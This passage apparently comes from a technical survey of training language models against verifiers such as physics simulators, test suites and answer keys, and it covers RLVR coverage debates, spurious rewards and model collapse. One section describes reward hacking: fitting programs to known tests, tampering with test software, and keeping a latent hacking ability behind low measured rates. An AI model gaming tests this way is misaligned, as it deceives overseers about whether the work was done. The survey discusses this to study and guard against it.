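Two other projects report success rates both in simulation and on real robots. *UniBYD* (2025) describes robot hands that succeeded in more than 95% of simulated attempts and 62% of real ones. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over a retractor, a tool for holding tissue aside, from a surgeon. The robot learned from simulated demonstrations, not from simulator scores, and it grasped the tool in 94% of simulated trials and 90% of real ones. Without one component, the instrument mask, the simulated rate fell only to 88% but the real rate fell to 22%, so a developer who relied on the simulator alone would have had little warning of the failure.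 Across eight versions of the system, simulated success ranged from 80% to 96% and real success from 22% to 90%.

### Language models trained on simulated physics problems

A simulator can also supply the correct answers for training a language model. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, generated random arrangements of blocks, pulleys, springs and other objects, ran them in the MuJoCo physics simulator and recorded the results. A program turned each record into a question, such as how fast block A is moving after three seconds. The models trained by RLVR on about 6,400 questions, and an answer counted as right if it was within 5% of the simulator's value.

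The table gives the percentage correct before and after training, on new simulated questions and on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad.

| Model | Simulated, before | Simulated, after | Olympiad, before | Olympiad, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8 | 12.5 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 16.3 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9 | 21.9 | 19.8 | 25.2 |

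Less than half of the largest model's 13-point gain carried over to the olympiad, where it gained 5.4 points, or about four problems. It also gained 17.9 points on physics questions from an Indian university entrance exam and 4.4 on a set of mathematics problems. These tests require less transfer than moving a robot from a simulator to the real world, because olympiad problems also describe idealised blocks and pulleys.

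Prabhudesai and colleagues also tried distillation. When they fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on 200,000 filtered solutions from stronger OpenAI models, its olympiad score fell by 3.9 points. They suspect that the fine-tuning moved the model too far from its starting point and made it forget general skills. In DeepSeek's experiments, however, distillation had worked better than reinforcement learning.

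Training can reward bad physics even when the answer key is correct. If a small block slides on a movable wedge, for example, a model that treats the two as a single object gets some questions right by accident. To find such questions, the researchers removed each object in turn or glued parts together, ran the simulation again, and discarded the question if the answer stayed the same. This filter eliminated about 15% of the questions. Training with the filter raised the smallest model's olympiad score from 5.7% to 13.2%, compared with 7.1% without it.

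### Programs that have to pass tests

For code, the verifier is usually a set of tests, which takes little compute to run, and the developer keeps or rewards the programs that pass. Unlike a proof in Lean, a test covers only the inputs that someone chose. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests check that [3, 1, 2] gives 3 and [5] gives 5. A program that returns the first number passes both. A third test, checking that [1, 4] gives 4, would catch the error.

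People usually write both the tasks and the tests. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model set its own tasks and used a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, to check them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. Take a program that squares a number and returns the last digit, so that 7 gives 9. The model might have to:

- predict the output from the program and the input 7;
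- find an input that gives 9, for which 3 is as good as 7;
- write the program from half of a set of examples, with the other half held back to check it.

The interpreter runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if it crashes or gives different outputs. In the first two kinds of task, running the program shows whether an answer is right, much as the rules of Go determine who won.

The same model proposes and solves the tasks, and is rewarded for both. A proposal earns nothing if the model always or never solves the task. Otherwise, it earns the share of attempts that failed, so a task solved one time in ten earns 0.9. This favours hard tasks that the model can sometimes solve. The process started from one program that returns its input unchanged.

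Zhao and colleagues compared the result with other models of 7 billion parameters. The scores are averages over three programming and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Curated training problems | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, the starting model | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AceCoder, same starting model | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| PRIME-Zero, same starting model | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
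| Open-Reasoner-Zero, general Qwen model | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, general Qwen model | – | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The 15-point rise in mathematics is remarkable because the model practised only on Python tasks. Some of it may come from learning to reason and answer in the expected way rather than from new mathematical ability. With ordinary fine-tuning to follow instructions, Qwen2.5-Instruct already scores 37.0. In code, Absolute Zero beats the best model trained on human-curated problems by only 0.3 points. When the starting model was Llama-3.1-8B, training on human-curated mathematics problems added 4.5 points, compared with 3.2 for Absolute Zero.

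All these scores come from one attempt per problem, so they show a single-attempt gain but not whether coverage, the share of problems solved within many attempts, also improved. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training. Qwen2.5-Coder had already learned from a vast amount of human-written code.

### Learning to repair software by breaking it

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues argue that self-play of this kind cannot give a model knowledge beyond what it already has and what the rules of its environment imply. They point out that a person alone with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language, but not what programmers have built into real software, so their system works on real code.

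One model plays two roles. As the bug injector, it explores a software project, works out how to run the project's tests, deletes or reverts some of the code, and then weakens the tests so that they miss the bug. As the solver, it is given the removed tests and must repair the code until all the relevant tests pass. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed on the original code and fail on the broken version, and that each changed file contributes to the bug. If a repair fails, the resulting faulty code becomes a new bug to solve.

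Wei and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers also trained the original model by reinforcement learning on the same projects, using issue descriptions and tests that humans had written or curated. The self-play model scored higher than this second model throughout training, even though its practice tasks contained no descriptions in ordinary language.

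A model that trained only on bugs from earlier runs did worse than one that kept creating new bugs, and a model that practised only injecting bugs fell below its starting level. Rewarding the injector for bugs of the right difficulty made almost no difference, perhaps because a few repair attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. *SWE-growth* (2026), a follow-up, adds that a valid bug isn't necessarily useful, and selects tasks that a stronger teacher solves more often than the student.

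People still wrote the software and most likely the tests that the injector found in it. The method removes the work of turning them into training problems, so a large collection of runnable software projects could itself become worth restricting.

### How often the tests are wrong

OpenAI has examined both of the benchmarks in that experiment. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark). Most of these faults make the tests reject correct programs. In one case, the tests require a function called get_annotation, a name the task never mentions.

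A model can pass a strict test like this through memory instead of skill. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from training, and a model trained on the original fix can reproduce the function name the test requires.

The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. AI investigators supervised by humans found tests that let incomplete repairs pass in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, while engineers found them in 9.4%. Both figures could be too low, because reviewers looked closely only at the 286 tasks flagged by an automatic filter. OpenAI no longer recommends either benchmark. The faults make the absolute scores of Wei and colleagues' models hard to interpret, but they matter less when comparing the two models, because both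 were scored with the same tests.

Deliberate searches for wrong solutions that pass the tests find higher rates. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, a collection of software tasks for training. For between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted at least one wrong solution. A task's tests can accept one wrong program and still reject nearly all the others, so this share is not the false positive rate f from the purity formula.

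Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that on one problem, extra tests generated by a program cut false positives from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also reduced the share of correct solutions accepted from 100% to 80.52%. If 5% of attempts are correct and the first two figures are shares of wrong programs accepted, purity rises from 21% to 59% under the purity formula. On other problems, the added tests ran so long that most correct programs timed out, or used inputs that the task had ruled out.

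### What models learn from tests they can pass without doing the task

Zhang directly measured how weak tests affect training. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 short programming tasks. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using a different set with about 105 per task. Zhang repeated the experiment with five random seeds and scored all the models on new tasks with the larger kind of test set.

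The copy trained with more tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead, and a true difference of more than 0.75 points was unlikely, according to the analysis. The weak tests had inflated the rewards by 8.37 points, but this did no measurable harm to the model's ability. Zhang also reviewed 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests and failed the stronger ones. About 48% contained real errors, and the rest had failed because of quirks in the tests.

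The model apparently did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of false positives did not grow after the first steps of training, and untrained models wrote the same wrong programs. This is reassuring, but the result covers only small models, short tasks and 400 training steps, and the wrong programs looked like honest mistakes.

Reward hacking is more serious. It means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by fitting a program to the known test cases or interfering with the software that runs the tests. To guard against this, Wei and colleagues restored the original test files before scoring each repair and deleted the project's history so that the model couldn't look up the correct code.

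A model that learns to hack its rewards can also start behaving badly in situations unrelated to the tests, according to work by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Zhang cites. In an experiment by Beigi and colleagues that Zhang describes, the hacking rate fell to 3% when training used an accurate reward, but the model kept the ability to hack. A developer who saw only the low rate could miss that remaining ability. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to ordinary faulty tests because, as Zhang notes, passing a weak test by mistake involves no intention to cheat.

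### The scope of a verifier

A verifier selects only for what it measures. The rules of Go reward winning, so AlphaGo Zero was not rewarded for playing like a professional. A simulator rewards success in its own version of physics, and a test suite rewards correct behaviour on the inputs it contains. If nobody tests whether a program is secure or easy to maintain, training on the test results does not directly reward improvement in either.

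Other abilities can still improve when they share skills with the task the verifier checks. Absolute Zero's model got better at mathematics by practising on Python, and the physics models also improved on mathematics problems. But the verifier didn't check those abilities, so only a separate test could show whether they had improved.

The pace of AI progress is consistent with this limit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures, coinciding with the arrival of reasoning models. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check automatically, and Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although its data from before reasoning models cover only about a year. WeirdML also involves programming,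 but it allows only five submissions and no outside tools, and progress on it possibly did not speed up because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

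## Whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers adds ability or makes existing ability reliable

Most of the RLVR results so far are scores on a single attempt, which can rise because the model has learned to solve new problems or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Much of the dispute over which happens began with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1.

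As *DeepSeek-R1* describes, DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers, using an answer key for mathematics and tests for code, and gave an equal reward for following the required format for reasoning and answer. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the attempts, because it had seen models exploit such judges in large-scale training. The training algorithm, GRPO, then raised the probability of the attempts that scored above the average for their question.

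Training lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its own steps and try alternatives. DeepSeek concludes that a model with the right incentives can develop advanced strategies without being taught how to reason. But the scores don't show how many of the problems the model could have solved before reinforcement learning if it had been given more attempts.

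### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made that comparison for several smaller models. Here the base model is the teacher and the trained model is the student. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and versions of these models that other groups had trained by RLVR. They also tested two programming models and one that solves problems that include pictures. Each model made up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

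With one attempt, the models trained with reinforcement learning were clearly better. As the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then generally overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO. The table shows its scores in percent on 821 new competition problems and on MATH-500.

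| Training steps | Competition, pass@1 | Competition, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the single-attempt gain came in the first 150 training steps, when pass@256 barely changed. Coverage fell mainly in later training. Three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared slightly raised pass@256 on the competition problems.

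They also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. For two AIME problems, they measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was as high as the probability of the base model's own more typical solutions.

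GRPO's formula helps explain these results. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, each reward equals the average and the update is zero, so the model learns only from problems it sometimes solves. Coverage can fall because training favours whichever method succeeds most often. Suppose half of a set of problems need a common method, which works in 30% of attempts, and the other half need a rare one, which works in 1%. The model's pass@1 is 15.5% and its pass@256 is 96%. If training teaches it to use only the common method, which then works in 90% of attempts on the first half, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

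AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and still surpassed every human player. Yue and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible texts than Go moves, so a language model has to rely on its pre-training to produce anything that earns a reward. Text that departs far from what the model learned in pre-training is usually nonsense. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 paper, similarly argues that without exploration from outside, RLVR mostly reweights solutions the model already produces.

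Distillation gave the opposite result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on R1's solutions, and the distilled version solved clearly more problems at every number of attempts. They conclude that a stronger teacher can supply methods that the student lacked. But this gain in coverage is over the student's starting point, not over its teacher, R1. R1 had learned much of its mathematics through RLVR, so the result doesn't show where those methods first came from.

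### Whether pass@k is a fair test

One objection is that allowing many attempts rewards lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had a correct answer and correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judged the reasoning in each attempt several times.

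By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another school contest, the base model also found sound solutions within a few attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva.

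Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the correct answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and q the share of attempts with sound reasoning. With many attempts per problem, the average weight that GRPO gives to a sound attempt is

(1 − q)(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is larger than β, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The result covers only the training problems, and it fails where a bad habit happens to produce right answers more often than sound reasoning does.

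The objection weakens the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, but it can't explain their programming results, because a program will almost never pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues had also read the models' solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The numbers for the hardest AIME problems were too small to support a conclusion. Wen and colleagues tested only one trained model closely and relied on a fallible judge.

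Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that coverage falls but draw a different conclusion. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 256, this rate is 256 when p is zero and almost zero when p is one in eight. Training typically makes eight attempts per problem, so even one success usually means pass@256 has little left to gain. Most updates still go to such problems, where they can narrow the model's range of methods without adding to coverage.

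In one experiment, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Restricting the updates to problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Those updates had no correct attempts to reinforce, so they presumably worked by making wrong attempts less likely.

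Yuan and colleagues also tracked individual problems during ordinary training. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of this change must be chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 about 60% of the time. Still, the experiment with restricted updates suggests that the loss of coverage depends on how developers train the model and isn't inherent to RLVR.

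### Longer training and larger models

Another reply is that the runs Yue and colleagues studied were too short. The best-known long run is ProRL, from Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025). *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended what the model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles with letters arranged on a grid. Wen and colleagues say that the ProRL researchers saw new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite a separate project that reported gains for up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting advantage on recent LiveCodeBench problems.

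In the largest published test, *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to a trillion-parameter base model, much as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero. After the first stage, the model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026, compared with 65.3% for a related model about a tenth of its size. Tang and colleagues think both sides of the dispute are partly right. They describe a "discovery" phase, in which the model's range expands, followed by a long "sharpening" phase, in which it becomes more reliable within that range. They also say the discovery phase unlocks dormant abilities, which is close to what the sceptics believe.

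### Problems that the base model never solves

The strongest evidence for new ability comes from tasks where the base model scores zero. Sun and colleagues built such tasks from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A typical task is to accept only robots whose tape contains green, green, red, blue, blue in that order. They invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen a solution in pre-training.

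Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, solved none of the 100 test problems in one group of tasks, even with 128 attempts at each. If all 12,800 attempts failed, its average success rate was probably below 0.03%. Ordinary GRPO made no progress, since every attempt earned the same reward of zero. Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages:

1. They rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This gave the model something to learn from, but after about 100 steps it stopped improving, with almost no fully correct programs.
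2. They switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, and then it suddenly jumped to nearly 100%.

This is a clear coverage gain, and partial credit from the verifier made it possible. Training first on an easier set of related tasks also worked, but training first on another set of similar difficulty did not, apparently because it required a different kind of reasoning. On a harder group of Manufactoria tasks, the model stayed at zero even with partial credit.

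The gain is also narrow. All the tasks in the group share one underlying method, and learning it doesn't show that the model can invent methods in general. Sun and colleagues tested this with a second kind of task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on simple cases, the model went from solving almost none to solving 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of the skills it had practised, such as a rotating container that also moves. But it still solved almost none of the problems that needed a new idea, such as spotting that certain starting positions make the motion repeat forever.

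### Combining skills that the model already has

Other studies also found that new combinations are easier to learn than new methods. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on and build trees of shapes it had not seen. It learned shallow, balanced trees first and still had trouble with some lopsided ones.

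The results in mathematics are weaker. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on single skills, but little improvement on many problems that combine them and almost none on problems that need a new strategy. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can join two working pieces of code, while a mathematical problem may need a different plan.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how practice on problems a model can already solve can help it solve ones it previously could not. The chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the rate to 90% per step, the model completes the same solution in 12% of attempts. This is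 a coverage gain by the definition used here, even though the model has learned no new kind of step. The distinction between adding ability and improving reliability therefore depends partly on task length.

### Gains from random rewards

A higher score after RLVR doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the verifier. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct answers with worse and worse signals. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

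| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo models, however, generally improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards.

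One explanation is that training brought out a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. The solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its solutions contained code. Shao and colleagues got a similar effect without training by making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python, which raised its score to 64.4%.

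Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues show that clipping can favour whatever the model already does often, even when the rewards carry no information. When they turned clipping off, the model's score rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipped training on random rewards works mainly by changing how varied the model's outputs are.

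Test contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, is another explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push the model to retrieve memorised answers. On AIME 2025, which was new to all the models, random and other faulty rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards worked clearly better.

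*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. It cites work that finds the clipping effect too small to matter and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, possibly because those models were already strong. These explanations can all be partly true, and none requires the model to have learned new mathematics.

### Controls for a claim of surpassing the teacher

Each of these findings suggests another way for a student's score to rise, and so a control that a convincing experiment needs.

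| Other reason for a higher score | Control |
|---|---|
| The student has learned the test's format | Give the teacher its best prompt, with worked examples |
| Any training would have brought out the same habit | Train a copy with random rewards |
| The student had extra practice | Train a copy on as much unfiltered data |
| The model remembers the test | Use problems written after its training data ended |
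| Some answers are lucky guesses | Check the reasoning, or use proofs or thorough tests |
| The teacher had too few attempts | Allow it hundreds or thousands, and state the number |
| One model family is unusual | Repeat the experiment with others |

The first control is the easiest to run because it requires no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least beat the original model with worked examples in its prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the random-reward control to estimate how much performance further training can bring out of a model without any information about which answers are right. Any additional gain from correct rewards is then better evidence that the verifier contributed something.

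The Manufactoria experiment meets most of these conditions. The programming language was new, the tests were hard to pass by luck, the base model had 128 attempts, and Sun and colleagues saw the same sudden improvement in other model families. They did not train a copy with random rewards, but the copy that received only pass/fail rewards learned nothing, so extra practice alone can't explain the result. R1-Zero's rise on AIME 2024 meets far fewer of the conditions, though few people would attribute a 62-point gain to format and memory alone.

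RLVR has therefore clearly produced single-attempt gains, even after allowing for contamination. It has also produced coverage gains, but the best evidence for these comes from narrow tasks and from training designed to increase coverage. In ordinary mathematics training, coverage has often stayed level or fallen. None of these experiments shows a frontier gain. For example, the best version of Tang and colleagues' model scored 93.2% on AIME 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.3%.

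### Why reliability matters on long tasks

A single-attempt gain can decide whether a model is useful. If the model gets each of a task's n steps right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of success is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which the model succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
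| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it succeeds in more than a third of attempts. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

In real tasks, a mistake is less likely to cause failure, because a model can often notice and correct it. If a verifier catches every failed step and the model gets one independent retry, a 90% success rate per step rises to 99%. But many tasks have no verifier available while the model is working. Training against a verifier can still help on those tasks by making the model right more often on its first attempt.

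AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, which fits this account. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the evaluation group METR, sped up by 40% that October. We can't tell from the timing alone how much of this acceleration RLVR caused.

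## How good the verifier must be, and what happens when it is a model

Many tasks that developers want models to learn have no proof checker or answer key. The verifiers for these tasks make more mistakes and are often models themselves. How many mistakes a developer can tolerate depends partly on what happens without a verifier.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline in quality that can follow when a model trains repeatedly on its own output or that of its predecessors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which the output drifted from the original data and lost variety. One cause is chance. Suppose 1% of a model's solutions use an unusual method, and the next training set contains 100 solutions. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses the method, in which case the next model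 sees no example of it and further rounds are unlikely to bring it back. Mistakes also accumulate, because each student copies its teacher's errors and adds some of its own.

In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B for five rounds on its own unfiltered solutions. Its score on new GSM8K problems fell from 21.9% to 15.3%, and the share of training problems it solved within eight attempts fell from 62.6% to 39.3%. A larger training set doesn't necessarily help. In their eigenvalue experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a student on 10 million unfiltered predictions, 50 times as many examples as its teacher was trained on, and it still did worse than the teacher.

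Collapse is not inevitable. Yi and colleagues cite studies that limited the damage by mixing in real data or keeping the data from earlier rounds. A single unfiltered round can help, as it did in Apple's self-distillation study, where the researchers changed how the model sampled its answers. But Amin and colleagues point out that the work on mixing in real data does not show continuous improvement, which a filter might provide.

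### How many errors a filter can let through

Feng and colleagues proved a condition for a simple case, in which a student learns to sort points into two classes from an unlimited number of labels written by an imperfect teacher. In the notation of the purity formula, the teacher is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share τ of the correct labels and a share f of the wrong ones. The student learns the correct rule perfectly if

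1 − p < 1 / (1 + f/τ),

and learns the exact opposite if the teacher's error rate, 1 − p, is above this threshold. The condition is the same as τp > (1 − p)f, which means that more than half of the kept labels are correct. With unlimited data the student follows the majority, so a narrow majority is enough.

A less accurate verifier was enough in the eigenvalue experiment. The teacher's predictions were within 1% of the truth about 20% of the time. With such a teacher and a verifier that accepts every correct prediction, the formula requires f, the share of wrong predictions accepted, to be below 25%. Feng and colleagues built verifiers that accepted all the correct predictions and varied f. The student overtook its teacher once f fell to roughly 54%, when only about a third of the kept predictions were correct. The theorem concerns a student that becomes perfect, and outperforming a teacher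 that is usually wrong is easier.

A weak verifier can also make extra data harmful. In simulations of the two-class problem, a student trained on about 10,000 examples from a weak verifier did better than one trained on more.

Choosing a good verifier is harder when no formula or answer key defines the right result. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a Meta model, on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human-written summaries. The model then summarised the whole collection, and the researchers tried three ways of choosing which of its summaries to train on:

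- Keeping the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones produced a student better than its teacher. With only the top eighth, the student even beat a model trained on all the human summaries.
- Keeping those to which Llama-2 itself gave the highest probability also produced a better student.
- Keeping those to which Llama-3 gave the highest probability worked no better than choosing at random, although Llama-3 writes better summaries than Llama-2.

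Their explanation is that Llama-2 tends to select summaries that are easy to learn from, whereas Llama-3's preferences are less related to the quality of Llama-2's summaries. A verifier's error rates therefore depend on which model's work it checks, and a more capable model can be a worse verifier. Llama-2 was also summarising articles it had not seen in its first round of fine-tuning, so the success of its own choices doesn't mean that it created information.

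### How little correct data is enough

A filter can only keep what the model already produces. Amin and colleagues asked how much correct data from outside would be needed to get past this limit. Their answer draws on boosting, an older machine learning technique that combines many weak classifiers, each slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one. Each new classifier concentrates on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Amin and colleagues reverse the roles, so that the learner is strong and the data are weak. Each round has three steps:

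1. The model makes several attempts at every problem, and a verifier keeps the correct ones.
2. An outside source, such as a group of human workers, answers the problems that the model failed. Only a share β of these answers has to be right, and nobody has to know which.
3. The model trains on both sets, together with the data from earlier rounds.

They prove that the model's accuracy on these problems approaches 100% for any β above zero. For example, if 5% of the outside answers are right, their bound guarantees 99% accuracy after about 147 rounds, provided the outside answers get a small enough weight in training. Each round supplies correct answers to at least 5% of the problems still unsolved, so the unsolved set shrinks exponentially. Once a problem has a correct answer in the training data, the model will sometimes reproduce it, and the verifier can then keep it in every later round.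 If β is zero, a model that starts out wrong about everything cannot find the right answers.

The proof covers only the training problems, and it assumes a verifier that never errs and a model that reproduces its training data exactly. The hardest assumption to meet in practice may be that β stays above a fixed level, because the problems left after each round are also hard for the outside source. Amin and colleagues recognise this and argue that people could keep β up by correcting the improved model's near misses instead of writing answers from scratch.

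The table shows their results on GSM8K, in percent.

| Training of Gemma 2 2B | New problems, one attempt | Training problems, within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 62.6 |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9 | 74.4 |
| Five rounds on its own correct solutions | 37.1 | 72.8 |
| Five rounds on its own correct solutions and outside answers | 44.6 | 84.3 |

The "outside answers" actually came from the original Gemma model, which made 56,000 attempts per round at the problems the trained model had failed. In the version shown, the correct attempts were then selected using the answer key, wherever there were any. The last row is therefore better evidence for the value of extra attempts on hard problems than for the value of weak data. On a programming benchmark with only 374 training problems, adding the outside answers raised the score on new problems only slightly, from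 32.0% to 32.8%.

### Why repeated rounds stop at what the verifier knows

What happens after many rounds with a verifier that makes systematic errors? Yi and colleagues studied this in linear regression, where a model estimates a list of numbers, θ, from noisy measurements. Their verifier has its own idea of θ, centred on a value θ_c, and accepts any data point that is close enough to what θ_c predicts. In each round the current model generates data, the verifier filters them, and the next model learns only from what remains. If θ_k is the estimate after k rounds, then

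E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + dσ² · Σ_j ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / n_j,

where ρ is a constant below 1, d is the number of values in θ, σ² is the noise, and n_j is the number of accepted examples in round j for each of those values. The sum runs over the rounds before k. The first term shrinks with every round, and the second vanishes if the data sets keep growing. The estimate therefore ends up at θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call the verifier's knowledge centre. The true value of θ does not appear in the bound at all.

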